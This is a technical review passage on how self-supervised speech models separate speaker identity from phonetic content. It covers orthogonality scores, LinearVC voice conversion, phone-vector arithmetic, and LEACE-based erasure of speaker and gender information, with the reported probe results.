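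Mohamed and colleagues introduced Cumulative Residual Variance (CRV) to deal with both problems. They start from the same averages and PCA, then remove the speaker directions one at a time, starting with the one that explains the most speaker variance. After each removal, they measure how much of the variance among the phone averages is left. The score is the area under the curve that plots this remaining phone variance against the share of speaker variance removed. A score of 1 means that the subspaces are orthogonal.

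With only two speakers and two phones, there is one speaker direction and one phone direction. Collapsing the speaker direction leaves all the phone variance in the square layout, for a CRV of 1, and half of it in the slanted layout, for a CRV of 0.5.

For a case with two speaker directions, say that the first carries 80% of the speaker variance and the second 20%. If collapsing the first leaves 90% of the phone variance and collapsing both leaves 85%, then

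CRV = 0.8 × 0.90 + 0.2 × 0.85 = 0.89.

If the first speaker direction had left 95% and both together still 85%, the score would be 0.93. The total loss is the same, but more of it comes from the minor speaker direction, which counts for less. Swapping the roles of speaker and phone generally gives a different score.

Mohamed and colleagues computed CRV for every layer of CPC-big, HuBERT, wav2vec 2.0, data2vec and two versions of WavLM. Phone–speaker orthogonality was high in all six models, including the five trained to fill in masked speech, which Liu and colleagues had not tested. High orthogonality therefore does not depend on training a model to predict future speech from past speech.

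The baselines were copies of CPC-big and HuBERT with random weights, and log Mel features, a standard description of the energy in 40 frequency bands. In untrained CPC-big, the first two speaker directions align strongly with the first two phone directions. Of the three representations plotted together, untrained CPC-big has the lowest orthogonality score, log Mel features come next, and trained CPC-big has the highest. Untrained HuBERT reaches a fairly high score in its final layers, but still scores below the trained models. Some of the orthogonality in a model like HuBERT must therefore come from its architecture and from speech itself, rather than from training.

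Mohamed and colleagues found that, across the layers of each trained model, those with more orthogonal subspaces (higher CRV) also had higher phone accuracy. The rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree perfectly, was between 0.54 and 0.78 for the five masked-prediction models and 1.0 for CPC-big, which has far fewer layers to rank. Pooled over all the models and baselines, phone accuracy correlated more strongly with how evenly the phone averages spread over their own directions (0.94) than with orthogonality (0.54). These correlations do not establish that orthogonality causes the accuracy, because good phone layers may be well organised in several respects. The correlation between speaker accuracy and orthogonality was not significant in any single model.

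### Other languages, tones and neighbouring phones

All of these models were trained and tested on English. Gubian and colleagues extended the measurement to their English, French, Mandarin and Vietnamese versions of wav2vec 2.0, testing each on those four languages and Thai. The phone and speaker subspaces were largely orthogonal in every combination, with no clear effect of training or test language.

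Gubian and colleagues also tested lexical tone. In Mandarin, Vietnamese and Thai, the pitch pattern of a syllable helps determine which word it is. Pitch also differs between people, so tone and speaker share an acoustic cue in a way that most phones and speakers do not. Collapsing the speaker directions left much of the variance among tones, but less than it left among phones. The advantage over a network with random weights was also smaller for tones. Tone and speaker were closest to orthogonal when a model was tested on the same tonal language it was pre-trained on, which suggests that a model has to learn some of this separation from examples.

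Comparing tones with phones can help explain why orthogonality arises. If independent variation is the cause, as Liu and colleagues argued, languages that restrict which tones go with which phones should show less orthogonality between the two. Gubian and colleagues measured this restriction separately for the start, middle and end of the syllable. They used adjusted mutual information, which is 0 when the phone doesn't help predict the tone and 1 when the phone determines the tone.

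| Part of the syllable | Mandarin | Vietnamese | Thai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.048 | 0.066 | 0.118 |
| Middle | 0.020 | 0.047 | 0.063 |
| End | 0.002 | 0.134 | 0.179 |

Tone and phone are most independent in Mandarin and least in Thai, and the languages rank in the same order by orthogonality score. With only three languages, a predicted order would match by chance one time in six, and Gubian and colleagues themselves call the evidence far from conclusive.

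At the other extreme, some attributes depend completely on the speaker. A person's gender or dialect normally stays the same throughout their recordings, so a group's average is a weighted average of its members' averages, and the directions between group averages must lie inside the speaker subspace. This dependence on the speaker also makes such attributes difficult to read. Herron, Rossato and colleagues (2026), in *Speaker Group Encoding in Self-supervised Speech Recognition Models*, found that their first linear probes for groups learned to recognise the individuals in the training set and did much worse on new people.

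Within the phonetic information, the subspaces for different phone positions are also nearly orthogonal. *Self-Supervised Speech Models Encode Phonetic Context via Position-dependent Orthogonal Subspaces* (Choi, Yeo and colleagues, 2026) studied the large versions of wav2vec 2.0, HuBERT and WavLM, in which a frame from the middle of one phone also carries information about its neighbours. If the vector for "voiced" were the same for every position, a voiced phone could not be distinguished, from its frame alone, from an unvoiced phone that follows a voiced one.

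To see how the models avoid this, Choi and colleagues averaged the central frames of voiced consonants and subtracted the average for unvoiced ones. They repeated this with the frames sorted by whether the previous phone was voiced, then the next, and so on up to two phones away. They did the same for seven other features, such as nasality and tongue height. The resulting difference vectors had much lower cosines between different positions than within the same position, in all three models and at every layer. The vectors also got shorter with distance from the central phone.

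The subspaces for neighbouring phones are nearly orthogonal, even though the phones are not independent, since every language favours some sequences over others. Strict independence is therefore not necessary for near-orthogonality. Choi and colleagues suggest that the subspaces are nearly orthogonal because a model has to represent which phone each feature belongs to. However, they compare the cosines between positions with those between vectors for the same position, which are related by design (high vowels are never low), rather than with a chance level. Chance would partly account for the low cosines between positions in a space of 1,024 dimensions.

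### What averaging hides

Every result about speakers and phones in this section rests on averages, and averages can be orthogonal while the individual sounds are not arranged as neatly. Take the square layout and move Ana's two phones further apart and Ben's closer together:

| | "ee" | "s" | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | (5, 1) | (0, 1) | (2.5, 1) |
| Ben | (3, 3) | (2, 3) | (2.5, 3) |
| Average | (4, 2) | (1, 2) | |

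The averages are the same as in the square layout, so the speaker direction is still vertical, the phone direction is still horizontal and the CRV is still 1. But collapsing the vertical direction leaves Ana's frames at 5 and 0 and Ben's at 3 and 2, so a classifier that can combine two thresholds always identifies the speaker. Adding (0, 2) to Ana's frames also no longer turns them into Ben's.

There is an acoustic reason to expect such distortions. A longer vocal tract lowers every formant by the same percentage, so a 10% drop moves a formant at 300 Hz by 30 Hz and one at 2,500 Hz by 250 Hz. The effect of the speaker therefore depends on the sound. A trained network could convert this into a constant shift, as taking logarithms would, but the averages don't show whether it has.

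Yang and Tang (2023), in *Towards Matching Phones and Speech Representations*, looked at individual frames instead. They applied PCA to all the frames of one phone, the vowel in "sit", from an APC model. The third-strongest direction of variation matched the first speaker direction, which probably separates male from female voices by pitch. The second speaker direction matched only the fifteenth-strongest. Most other phones gave similar results in both APC and CPC. At least one speaker difference is therefore common to many phones, as a constant shift would be. The two stronger directions could come from neighbouring sounds or from distortions peculiar to each speaker, and this comparison cannot distinguish between these causes.

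A more flexible description lets each speaker transform the content instead of shifting it. Van Niekerk, Letendre and colleagues (2026), in *Factorized Self-Supervised Speech Tokenization*, build on the factorisation behind LinearVC and model the WavLM features of speaker k as

X_k = C · S_k + E_k

where C is a table of content shared by everyone, with one row per frame, S_k is a matrix for that speaker and E_k is noise. If Δ_k is the difference between S_k and the average speaker's matrix, a frame with content c deviates from the average voice by c · Δ_k, which changes with c. A linear map W that recovers the content has to make c · Δ_k · W small for every speaker and every sound. This is a stricter kind of orthogonality than a right angle between averages.

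Van Niekerk and colleagues estimated the model from 251 LibriSpeech readers, using 12 dimensions for content. Inverting a speaker's own matrix recovered the content better than inverting the average one, so the differences between the matrices matter. Some of these differences may still reflect simple shifts, because the model has no separate term for a shift and must express it through S_k. A single map fitted to many speakers at once recovered the content better than either inverse, without using speaker identity, and its error levelled off at about 50 training speakers. The content it recovers is itself estimated from frames matched across speakers, which favours what those speakers share. Even so, the result suggests that WavLM has a small set of directions in which different people's versions of a sound largely agree, whether or not the rest of the space is distorted from one speaker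 to the next.

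## Changing the voice without changing the words

Researchers can test whether speaker and content can be changed independently by changing the model's vectors, synthesising speech from them, and measuring both the voice and the words. This test gives stronger evidence than a successful probe or a right angle between averages, because it shows whether changing the vectors affects what people hear.

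*Decodability Is Not Controllability* (2026) reports an experiment on a speech synthesiser that reads out a text in the voice of a reference recording. The difference between the network's internal vectors for two speakers was added at various depths and positions, always with the same overall size. Probes could identify the speaker at every depth, but adding the difference moved the output towards the target voice mainly at the early positions of the reference recording.

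Interventions have weaknesses too. A vocoder may produce poor speech from vectors unlike those it was trained on, even if the representation is well organised. A convincing conversion also does not prove that the vectors contain no information about the source speaker.

### How LinearVC converts a voice

Kamper and colleagues built LinearVC from one matrix per pair of speakers. They ran recordings of both speakers through WavLM Large and took the output of layer 6, a vector of 1,024 numbers for each frame. They then matched each source frame to the target frame whose vector was at the smallest angle to its own. The speakers don't need to have read the same text, because a few minutes of speech contain most sounds in many contexts. But the matching assumes that frames of the same phone lie close together even when the voices differ.

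They then wrote the source frames as the rows of a matrix X and their partners as the rows of Y, and found the matrix W that minimises

‖Y − XW‖²

which is the sum of the squared differences between the converted frames and their partners. To convert a new utterance, they multiplied each of its frames by W and passed the results to a vocoder. No step uses a transcript or phone labels.

The main test used 40 LibriSpeech readers, with 2.7 minutes of speech from each to fit the matrices. Kamper and colleagues converted five other utterances from each reader into the 39 other voices, for a total of 7,800 conversions. The converted speech had a word error rate of 4.9%, against 4.3% for the original recordings. Comparing it with real speech from the target speakers gave an equal error rate of 33.6%.

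An older method, kNN-VC, skips the matrix and sends the matched target frames straight to the vocoder. It reached a higher EER of 38.9%, but listeners rated the two methods almost equally similar to the target, giving kNN-VC 67.2 out of 100 and LinearVC 67.5. Kamper and colleagues warn against reading much into small differences in EER.

### Is the voice an added vector?

The simplest account of a frame is additive:

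x = p + s + noise

where p depends only on the phone and s only on the speaker. Ben's version of any phone then differs from Ana's by s_Ben − s_Ana, whatever the phone. Adding that one vector to all of Ana's frames, an operation called translation, would turn her voice into his. The account survives the finding of Choi and colleagues that a frame also carries vectors for the neighbouring phones. These make p a sum of several content vectors, but the difference between the speakers stays constant.

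Kamper and colleagues tested what translation can do by restricting the map they fitted. The table gives their results on a second set of 40 readers and the number of adjustable values in each kind of map.

| Map | Free parameters | EER | WER |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original recordings) | – | – | 4.1% |
| Translation | 1,024 | 7.7% | 5.0% |
| Rotation and reflection | 523,776 | 27.7% | 5.1% |
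| Rotation, reflection and translation | 524,800 | 28.3% | 5.0% |
| Any matrix | 1,048,576 | 31.8% | 5.4% |
| Any matrix and translation | 1,049,600 | 31.8% | 5.5% |

Every map preserves the words about equally well. Kamper and colleagues report that translation changes the voice considerably but does not make it sound much like the target. Allowing rotations and reflections instead adds 20 percentage points to the EER. If the additive account were right, translation should have done about as well as the other maps, so its weaker result suggests that a voice is not a single added direction.

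The matching step probably makes the fitted shift too small, because it favours target frames that resemble the source. But this can't explain the gap, since Kamper and colleagues fitted all the maps to pairs chosen in the same way.

*SSL-GMMVC* repeated the comparison with six other speakers and a different verifier. Translation had an EER of only 0.6–0.7% regardless of how much speech was used for fitting, while an unrestricted map reached about 26% with 50 or more short utterances. With 200 utterances, listeners also rated the unrestricted map's output as more similar to the target, at 2.75 out of 4 compared with 1.58 for translation. Neither study reports the EER of unconverted speech, so it is unclear how much of the 7.7% in the first study comes from errors the verifier would make without any conversion.

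In *Eta-WavLM*, Ruggiero, Testa and colleagues (2025) tested the additive account by subtraction. They used linear regression to predict WavLM's layer-15 frames from a speaker embedding of the whole utterance, which gives the same vector for every frame, and then subtracted that vector. If the voice were an added vector that the embedding captured fully, this would remove the voice completely. Instead, a classifier's accuracy in telling ten speakers apart fell from 82.3% to 55.7%, still far above the 10% or so expected by chance.

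Part of that remainder may be due to the embedding. With two other embedding networks, accuracy after subtraction was about 66%, so a better embedding than any of the three might remove more. Subtraction also improved voice conversion. When Ruggiero and colleagues trained a synthesiser to speak in one target voice, using the features after subtraction lowered the WER from 4.6% to 3.8% and made the output resemble the source speaker less. An added vector therefore accounts for some of the voice, but apparently not for most of what identifies a person.

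### Rotation or flexibility?

A rotation in 1,024 dimensions has one angle for every pair of dimensions, or 1,024 × 1,023 / 2 = 523,776 free parameters, about 500 times as many as a translation. It may do better because it is more flexible, rather than because one voice is a rotated copy of another. Kamper and colleagues tested the maps on utterances they had not used for fitting, so overfitting is not the concern, but a flexible map can still succeed for several reasons.

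One possibility is that each sound needs its own shift. In the uneven layout at the end of the previous section, Ana's "ee" and "s" are at (5, 1) and (0, 1), and Ben's are at (3, 3) and (2, 3). Converting "ee" takes a shift of (−2, 2) and converting "s" takes (2, 2), so no single translation works. A single matrix does:

W = | 0.2  0 |
    | 2    3 |

Multiplying (5, 1) by W gives 5 × (0.2, 0) + 1 × (2, 3) = (3, 3), and multiplying (0, 1) by W gives (2, 3). A matrix can therefore imitate shifts that depend on the sound, so its success does not show that the true relation between voices is a rotation.

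*SSL-GMMVC* helps narrow down the explanations. It divides the space into up to four regions, fits a separate map for each, and blends the maps according to where a frame lies. With two regions, the division tends to separate resonant sounds, such as vowels and "m", from noisier ones, such as "s" and "t". The table shows the results when the maps are fitted on 200 utterances. The parameter counts exclude the values that locate the regions.

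| Map | Regions | Free parameters | EER | WER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | 1 | 1,024 | 0.7% | 3.2% |
| Shift and scale each dimension | 1 | 2,048 | 1.6% | 3.1% |
| Shift and scale each dimension | 2 | 4,096 | 3.1% | 3.0% |
| Shift and scale each dimension | 4 | 8,192 | 4.2% | 3.0% |
| Any matrix and translation | 1 | 1,049,600 | 25.9% | 2.6% |
| Any matrix and translation | 4 | 4,198,400 | 27.3% | 3.0% |

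Quadrupling the parameters of the unrestricted map adds only 1.4 points, so extra parameters alone do little to raise the EER. The large gain comes from letting each output number depend on all the input numbers. One matrix does almost as well as four, which suggests that the relation between two voices is close to linear across the whole space.

These results still do not distinguish rotation from sound-dependent shifts, because four regions are too few to give each phone its own shift. Giving each of 39 phones its own shift would take 39,936 parameters, less than a tenth as many as a rotation. Comparing a rotation with these per-phone shifts would be a fairer test than comparing it with a single shift.

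Flexible maps also need more speech. With ten utterances of two to three seconds each, the unrestricted map in *SSL-GMMVC* had an EER of 9.6% and a WER of 12.2%. With 20, the EER rose to 22.8% and the WER fell to 3.7%, both improvements. *Shared-State Local Translations for Training-Free Voice Conversion* (Qu, Panariello and colleagues, 2026) allowed only one utterance from the target speaker. LinearVC's WER then rose to 47.7%, probably because determining its matrix takes at least 1,024 pairs of frames, or about 20 seconds of speech.

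The paper's own method, StateVC, sorts the frames of both speakers into at most four shared regions and gives each region its own shift. It had a word error rate (WER) of 8.0%, and listeners rated it the most similar to the target of the nine systems compared. Also rescaling dimensions within each region, or mixing them two at a time, hardly improved similarity and raised the WER to about 8.4%. Allowing more regions improved similarity only slightly.

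This doesn't show that shifts describe the space better than rotations. Regional shifts could be the best choice for a few seconds of speech without being the best description of the space, and mixing two dimensions at a time is far from a full rotation. The automatic similarity score that Qu and colleagues used is also a poor guide, because LinearVC's barely intelligible output scored highest.

The fitted matrices in *SSL-GMMVC* typically turn a frame by 25 to 30 degrees. They turn the best-preserved directions least and strongly shrink many of the others, a pattern the study calls a contractive rotation. Some of the shrinkage may come from the fitting, since least squares shrinks any direction in which the matched frames disagree, whether the cause is the speakers' voices or poor matches.

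Kamper and colleagues conclude that speaker and content lie in distinct subspaces, in line with the near-orthogonality that Liu and colleagues found. Their results fit better with the view that speakers share a set of sounds but each arrange them differently. The low WER under every map supports a content structure common to all speakers. But if each speaker had a fixed position in a separate speaker subspace, a translation within that subspace would have been enough to change the voice. A rotation of the whole vector generally turns the phone directions as well.

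### A content space shared by speakers

The factorised version of LinearVC approximates speaker k's frames as C · S_k, where, as in the previous section, C is the shared content and S_k is that speaker's matrix. Kamper and colleagues chose one speaker, found matching frames from all the others and placed the matrices side by side. They then computed C and all the S_k at once with a singular value decomposition, which finds the few dimensions that best reproduce a matrix. The number of dimensions kept is the rank.

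To convert an utterance, they computed

X_target = X_source · S_source⁺ · S_target

where S_source⁺ is the pseudoinverse, the closest thing to an inverse for a matrix that is not square. The first multiplication undoes the source speaker's arrangement to recover the content, and the second applies the target's.

Content can be captured in few dimensions. At rank 16, the character error rate (WER counted in letters) was below 4%, compared with 2.1% for the original recordings, and it was lowest at rank 24. At such low ranks, though, the output did not sound much like the target speaker. The EER rose with rank but fell above 200, probably because features of the source speaker began to leak into C.

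Kamper and colleagues settled on a rank of 100. On the main test, this gave a WER of 4.7% and an EER of 35.2%, and listeners heard no significant difference from ordinary LinearVC. The map passes every frame through 100 dimensions out of 1,024, so most of the space is unnecessary for a good conversion.

The method requires a matrix for the source speaker. In *Universal Speech Content Factorization*, Li Xinyuan, Cai and colleagues (2026) replaced the source matrices with a single map from speech to content, which they fitted to 40 speakers and applied to new ones. They estimated the target's matrix from ten seconds of speech. The word error rate was 2.7%, the same as for LinearVC with about eight minutes of speech per speaker. Similarity to the target was lower, at 0.52 against 0.62 for LinearVC, on a scale where 1 is identical. It rose to 0.56 with 40 seconds of target speech and then levelled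 off.

They also tried extracting the content with the pseudoinverse of an unrelated speaker's matrix. The output kept the words, with a WER of 2.3%, but its similarity to the target fell to 0.42. The directions that carry the words therefore seem to be largely the same for all speakers, while copying a voice accurately depends on details that differ between them.

The content vectors that this method extracts still contain some information about the speaker. Li Xinyuan and colleagues compared frames of the same phone and tested how well the vectors could be used to tell whether two frames came from the same person. The equal error rate was 21.8% for the original WavLM vectors and 36.4% for the content vectors, where chance is 50%. The rate for the content vectors was almost the same when they kept all 1,024 dimensions, so discarding dimensions does not fully explain the loss of speaker information.

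### Changing a phone by adding a direction

Adding a vector works better for phones than for voices. A second 2026 study, *[b] = [d] - [t] + [p]* by Choi, Yeo and colleagues, tested whether speech models support the kind of arithmetic in which "king" minus "man" plus "woman" gives "queen". The sounds "d" and "t" differ in voicing, the vibration of the vocal folds, and so do "b" and "p". If a model represents voicing as a direction, subtracting the vector for "t" from the vector for "d" and adding the result to the vector for "p" should give "b".

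They checked this for 19 features of speech sounds in English and 95 other languages. An analogy succeeded if the result was more similar to the intended phone than other phones were, on average, but less similar than another recording of that phone. The table shows the success rate at each model's best layer and, for comparison, the rate for MFCC, a standard description of the spectrum.

| Representation | English | 95 other languages |
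|---|---|---|
| WavLM | 92% | 93% |
| HuBERT | 94% | 45% |
| wav2vec 2.0 | 61% | 39% |
| MFCC | 19% | 19% |

All three models were trained only on English, yet WavLM did as well on the other languages as on English, even though 68% of the analogies in those languages involve a phone that English lacks.

The criterion is lenient because a result passes even if it is only slightly closer to the right phone than to the others. The baseline also depends on the procedure, since its success rate for English rose to 67% when Choi and colleagues isolated each phone's audio before computing the MFCCs. The arithmetic is also approximate. A voicing vector from one pair of phones, such as "b" and "p", typically had a cosine similarity of only about 0.5 with the vector from all consonants.

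Their second experiment changed the speech itself. For each feature, they took a difference of averages, as in their study of neighbouring phones. They multiplied it by a number between −5 and 5 and added the result to the frames of a single phone. A vocoder then turned the altered WavLM vectors into sound. For all eight features tested, the acoustics changed in the expected direction, usually by more when the multiplier was larger. Adding the voicing vector to "b" made the vocal folds start vibrating earlier. Adding the lip-rounding vector to the vowel in "beet" lowered its formants as rounding would, although English has no such rounded vowel.

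The same procedure had little or no effect on the acoustics when applied to MFCCs, even with the version that had passed 67% of the analogies. The intervention therefore showed a difference between MFCCs and neural features that was only partly visible in the analogy test.

The contrast with voices is less sharp than these results suggest, because the two kinds of experiment are judged by different standards. A phonological vector succeeds if a measurement such as a formant moves the right way, but voice conversion succeeds only if the output passes for a particular person. Translation also changes the voice by the easier standard. Choi and colleagues measured the altered phone but not the speaker, so their experiment shows control over content without showing that the voice stays the same.

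### Do the phone vectors hold across speakers?

There is a direct connection between phone vectors and the additive account of the voice. Write x(p, k) for the average frame of phone p from speaker k. If the difference between "ee" and "s" is the same for Ana and Ben, then

x(ee, Ana) − x(s, Ana) = x(ee, Ben) − x(s, Ben)

and rearranging gives

x(ee, Ben) − x(ee, Ana) = x(s, Ben) − x(s, Ana)

so the difference between the speakers is the same for both phones. If phone vectors held exactly for every speaker, one translation would convert all of a person's phone averages. The weak results of translation therefore suggest either that the vectors hold only approximately or that much of a voice lies in how frames vary around the averages. The choice of layer may also matter, because the conversion experiments used layer 6 of WavLM and the phonological ones used its final layer.

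Approximate vectors could still pass Choi and colleagues' tests. In the uneven layout, the difference between "ee" and "s" is (5, 0) for Ana and (1, 0) for Ben, so the average is (3, 0). Adding this average to Ana's "s" gives (3, 1), which falls short of her "ee" at (5, 1). Adding it to Ben's "s" gives (5, 3), which overshoots his "ee" at (3, 3). Both sounds still move in the right direction, and a larger multiplier moves them further, so the correlation across many utterances would be strong despite these errors.

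In the second experiment, Choi and colleagues took the English vectors from the training part of TIMIT, a collection of recordings from 630 speakers, and applied them to the test part, which contains different people. The vectors therefore work for new speakers on average. The paper does not break down the results by speaker, so they do not show how much the effect varies between people.

Research on dysarthria, speech impairment caused by neurological damage, provides measurements for individual speakers. Muller, Ortiz Barrañón and Roberts (2026), in *Training-Free Cross-Lingual Dysarthria Severity Assessment via Phonological Subspace Analysis*, computed feature directions in HuBERT from healthy speakers of each language. They then measured how well each direction separated two groups of sounds from one person, using d′, the distance between the groups divided by their spread.

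For three consonant features in five languages, the average d′ of healthy speakers ranged from 1.9 to 5.6. If the sounds follow bell curves of equal width, a threshold halfway between the groups would sort about 82% of them correctly at a d′ of 1.9 and more than 99% at 5.6. The shared directions therefore separate healthy speakers' sounds reasonably well, though the same speakers helped to define those directions. *Phonological Subspace Collapse Is Aetiology-Specific and Cross-Lingually Stable* (Muller, Ortiz Barrañón and Roberts, 2026) extended the method to 3,374 speakers, 12 languages and six models. Rankings of speakers by how well separated their sounds were came out broadly similar across models, with rank correlations above 0.77.

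Separation was much weaker in speakers with severe dysarthria, whose average d′ for English nasal sounds was 1.6, compared with 4.3 in healthy speakers. Their sounds may be less distinct, or the directions estimated from healthy speakers may fit them badly. Errors in locating phones in their recordings also lower the score. A high d′ shows that a speaker's own phone difference has a large component along the shared direction, but the two vectors could still differ. A direct test would add a voicing vector estimated from one speaker to another speaker's speech, then compare the result with adding the second speaker's own vector.

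## What remains after speaker information is removed

A converted voice can sound right even though the altered vectors still carry traces of the original speaker. Researchers look for these traces by removing speaker information from a representation and training probes on what remains. Liu and colleagues did this in 2023 and found that removal worked well for the people whose speech had defined the speaker directions, but much less well for anyone else. Later studies have measured this gap more precisely and helped explain it.

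### Scoring a subspace

Naowarat and colleagues compute four measures from linear probes trained inside and outside a chosen speaker subspace. Each measure is bounded, because a linear probe trained on part of a vector should not outperform one trained on all of it, and no probe should do worse than always guessing the most common label.

| Measure | What it is | Best case | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
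| Retention | Speaker accuracy inside | Speaker accuracy on full vectors | Guessing the commonest speaker |
| Leakage | Speaker accuracy outside | Guessing the commonest speaker | Speaker accuracy on full vectors |
| Purity | Phone error inside | Error of guessing the commonest phone | Phone error on full vectors |
| Interference | Phone error outside | Phone error on full vectors | Error of guessing the commonest phone |

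For a phone subspace, speaker and phone swap roles.

A toy example shows why retention needs leakage beside it. Take again the square layout with a third number that copies the second, which puts Ana's "ee" and "s" at (4, 1, 1) and (1, 1, 1), and Ben's at (4, 3, 3) and (1, 3, 3). Two different one-dimensional subspaces now look like "the" speaker subspace:

| Subspace | Retention | Leakage | Purity | Interference |
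|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second number only | 100% | 100% | 50% | 0% |
| Diagonal of second and third | 100% | 50% | 50% | 0% |

Both directions identify the speaker perfectly and contain no information about the phone, but only deleting the diagonal removes both copies of the speaker information. That deletion moves both people's "ee" to (4, 0, 0), where a probe can identify the speaker no better than chance.

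Using a trained classifier's weights as the subspace tends to leave speaker information behind in the same way. Suppose both copies are noisy and the noise in the third number has twice the standard deviation. The best linear classifier then gives the second number four times the weight of the third. Collapsing that direction, (0, 4, 1), leaves the two speakers' averages about 1.5 apart, compared with 2.8 before. A difference remains because the weights are chosen to tell the speakers apart as well as possible, not to capture every difference between them.

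### Making the averages equal

Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, proved that no linear classifier can beat a constant guess if and only if all the classes have the same average vector. For the usual (convex) measures of error, a linear classifier's average loss on a class is at least as large as its loss on the class's average vector. If all the averages are the same, the classifier can therefore do no better than if it saw the same vector every time, in which case a constant guess is the best it can do. If the averages differ, some small shift of the weights away from zero always lowers the loss.

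Many edits make the averages equal. LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, is the linear one that moves the vectors least:

x′ = x − W⁻¹PW(x − μ)

Here μ is the average of all the vectors. The matrix W whitens the data by rescaling and mixing the dimensions so that they are uncorrelated and have equal variance. P keeps only the whitened directions along which the class averages differ, and W⁻¹ converts the result back to the original space, where the formula subtracts it.

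In the slanted layout, where the speaker averages differ by (2, 2), removing that diagonal with a right-angle projection brought the phones closer together. LEACE also removes the diagonal, but it slides each frame along it until the second number equals the overall average of 2. Both people's "ee" lands at (5, 2) and both people's "s" at (2, 2), still 3 apart. Belrose and colleagues call this an oblique projection. The condition for erasure determines only which directions are removed, so different methods can move the points to different places.

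The extra distance does not help a linear probe, because LEACE stretches the noise by the same factor. The results of the two methods differ only in scale. LEACE's smaller edit matters when the rest of a network still has to use the vectors. Clean removal by LEACE is also not evidence that the speaker and phone directions are orthogonal, since they meet at 45 degrees in this example.

The guarantee covers only linear classifiers, and it depends on the averages in the data used to fit the method. The averages can differ slightly in new recordings, and by a large amount when the recordings are of new people.

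### Two gender subspaces in BERT

Naowarat and colleagues first tried their measures on text. They used short biographies, each labelled with one of 28 professions and one of two genders, and represented each biography as a single vector from the language model BERT. They fitted each subspace on one part of the data, trained the probes on a second and tested them on a third. All results are percentages.

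| Subspace | Method | Retention | Leakage | Purity | Interference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | Classifier weights | 99.3 | 98.7 | 70.0 | 25.5 |
| | LEACE | 99.3 | 58.6 | 70.0 | 26.5 |
| | Best case | 99.1 | 53.5 | 70.0 | 25.3 |
| Profession | Classifier weights | 77.7 | 63.8 | 13.5 | 0.8 |
| | LEACE | 76.0 | 30.0 | 26.6 | 15.1 |
| | Best case | 74.7 | 30.0 | 46.5 | 0.9 |

The first two rows show the toy example's result in a real model. Both subspaces predict gender almost perfectly. After the classifier's subspace is removed, a new probe still predicts gender correctly 98.7% of the time, compared with 58.6% after LEACE, which is about five points above chance. BERT therefore stores gender redundantly, and more than one subspace represents it equally well by the usual test. Naowarat and colleagues conclude that an angle or a shape measured in one high-retention subspace may not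 hold in another. That warning applies to any study measuring geometry in directions taken from a probe.

Erasing gender hardly affects profession, but erasing profession with LEACE raises the error for gender from 0.9% to 15.1%. A subspace for 28 professions has far more dimensions than one for two genders, so it can overlap more with other features. Some of the overlap comes from the correlation between gender and profession in the biographies.

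*A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing* (Guerner, Liu and colleagues, 2023) gives an extreme example of such correlation. In a hypothetical text, the verb is "go" in 70% of cases, always singular, and "walk" in the other 30%, always plural. Even if a model keeps grammatical number in one dimension and the choice of verb in another, the verb alone determines the number, which amounts to 0.88 bits of information. Eliminating this leakage would require deleting the verb as well. Guerner and colleagues avoid the problem by recombining the two parts of the representation as if they were independent before measuring the information in each.

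LibriSpeech comes close to that independence by itself, so high leakage there is harder to blame on the data.

### Phones and speakers in HuBERT

For speech, Naowarat and colleagues used layer 11 of the base HuBERT model, which has 768 dimensions per frame. They fitted the subspaces on five hours of LibriSpeech from 40 readers. They then trained the probes on 70% of the frames from each of 40 different readers and tested them on the remaining 30%, so the probes learned to identify readers whose speech was not used to fit the subspaces.

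The comparison covered five ways of finding a subspace, with random directions as a baseline. Logistic regression uses the weights of a linear classifier. Linear discriminant analysis looks for directions in which the class averages differ most relative to the spread within each class. Centroid PCA, Liu and colleagues' method, applies principal component analysis to the class averages. The covariance method uses the covariance between vectors and labels, which spans the differences between class averages. The fifth method is LEACE.

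The first table gives the results for the phone subspace, again in per cent. Purity and interference here are errors in identifying the speaker.

| Method | Retention | Leakage | Purity | Interference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 57.9 | 87.6 | 92.5 | 22.5 |
| Logistic regression | 87.0 | 85.6 | 93.1 | 22.6 |
| Discriminant analysis | 82.5 | 86.0 | 94.6 | 22.0 |
| Centroid PCA | 76.6 | 29.6 | 94.6 | 21.1 |
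| Covariance | 76.6 | 29.6 | 94.8 | 21.1 |
| LEACE | 82.6 | 29.6 | 94.3 | 21.2 |
| Best case | 87.8 | 7.8 | 97.3 | 20.1 |

For the speaker subspace, purity and interference are errors in identifying the phone.

| Method | Retention | Leakage | Purity | Interference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 7.5 | 77.4 | 42.3 | 12.4 |
| Logistic regression | 47.3 | 63.0 | 73.8 | 12.4 |
| Discriminant analysis | 48.8 | 63.6 | 88.3 | 12.4 |
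| Centroid PCA | 18.1 | 54.3 | 38.7 | 12.5 |
| Covariance | 18.0 | 54.4 | 39.4 | 12.5 |
| LEACE | 48.9 | 54.4 | 88.3 | 12.5 |
| Best case | 79.9 | 2.7 | 92.2 | 12.2 |

Phones separate well from speaker information. LEACE's phone subspace keeps most of the phone information and almost none about the speaker, and erasing it barely affects speaker recognition. Naowarat and colleagues describe phones as contained, which slightly overstates the result, because a probe outside the subspace still identifies the right phone in 29.6% of frames, compared with 7.8% by chance. The phone categories were the same in all three datasets, so the new readers' phone averages must differ somewhat from those of the first 40 readers.

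The speaker subspace alone gives 48.9% speaker identification accuracy, where 79.9% is possible, and the roughly 728 dimensions outside it still identify the correct speaker out of 40 in 54.4% of frames. Removing the subspace lowers the phone probe's accuracy by only 0.3 points. By these measures, speaker information is disentangled from phone information but is not confined to the speaker subspace.

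LEACE nearly matches discriminant analysis on retention and purity, and the covariance method on leakage and interference. This is because LEACE deletes the same directions as the covariance method, so a linear probe can recover the same information from what remains. It also uses the same weighted sums as discriminant analysis to calculate how far to move each frame, so its inside part carries the same information as that method's subspace. The same match appears in Naowarat and colleagues' results for BERT.

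The speaker directions found by centroid PCA also carry phone information. A probe confined to them misidentifies only 38.7% of phones, slightly fewer than a probe confined to 40 random directions. The earlier evidence for orthogonality came from other models, in which Liu and colleagues measured average angles close to 90 degrees. But phones vary so much more than speakers that even a small overlap can bring a lot of phone information into a speaker subspace. Removing the speaker directions does little harm because the same phone information is also available in other directions.

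Using another HuBERT layer does not solve the problem. With LEACE, the early layers retain more about the speaker but also leak more, while the middle layers retain less and leak less. Interference stays close to its best case in every layer, for both kinds of subspace.

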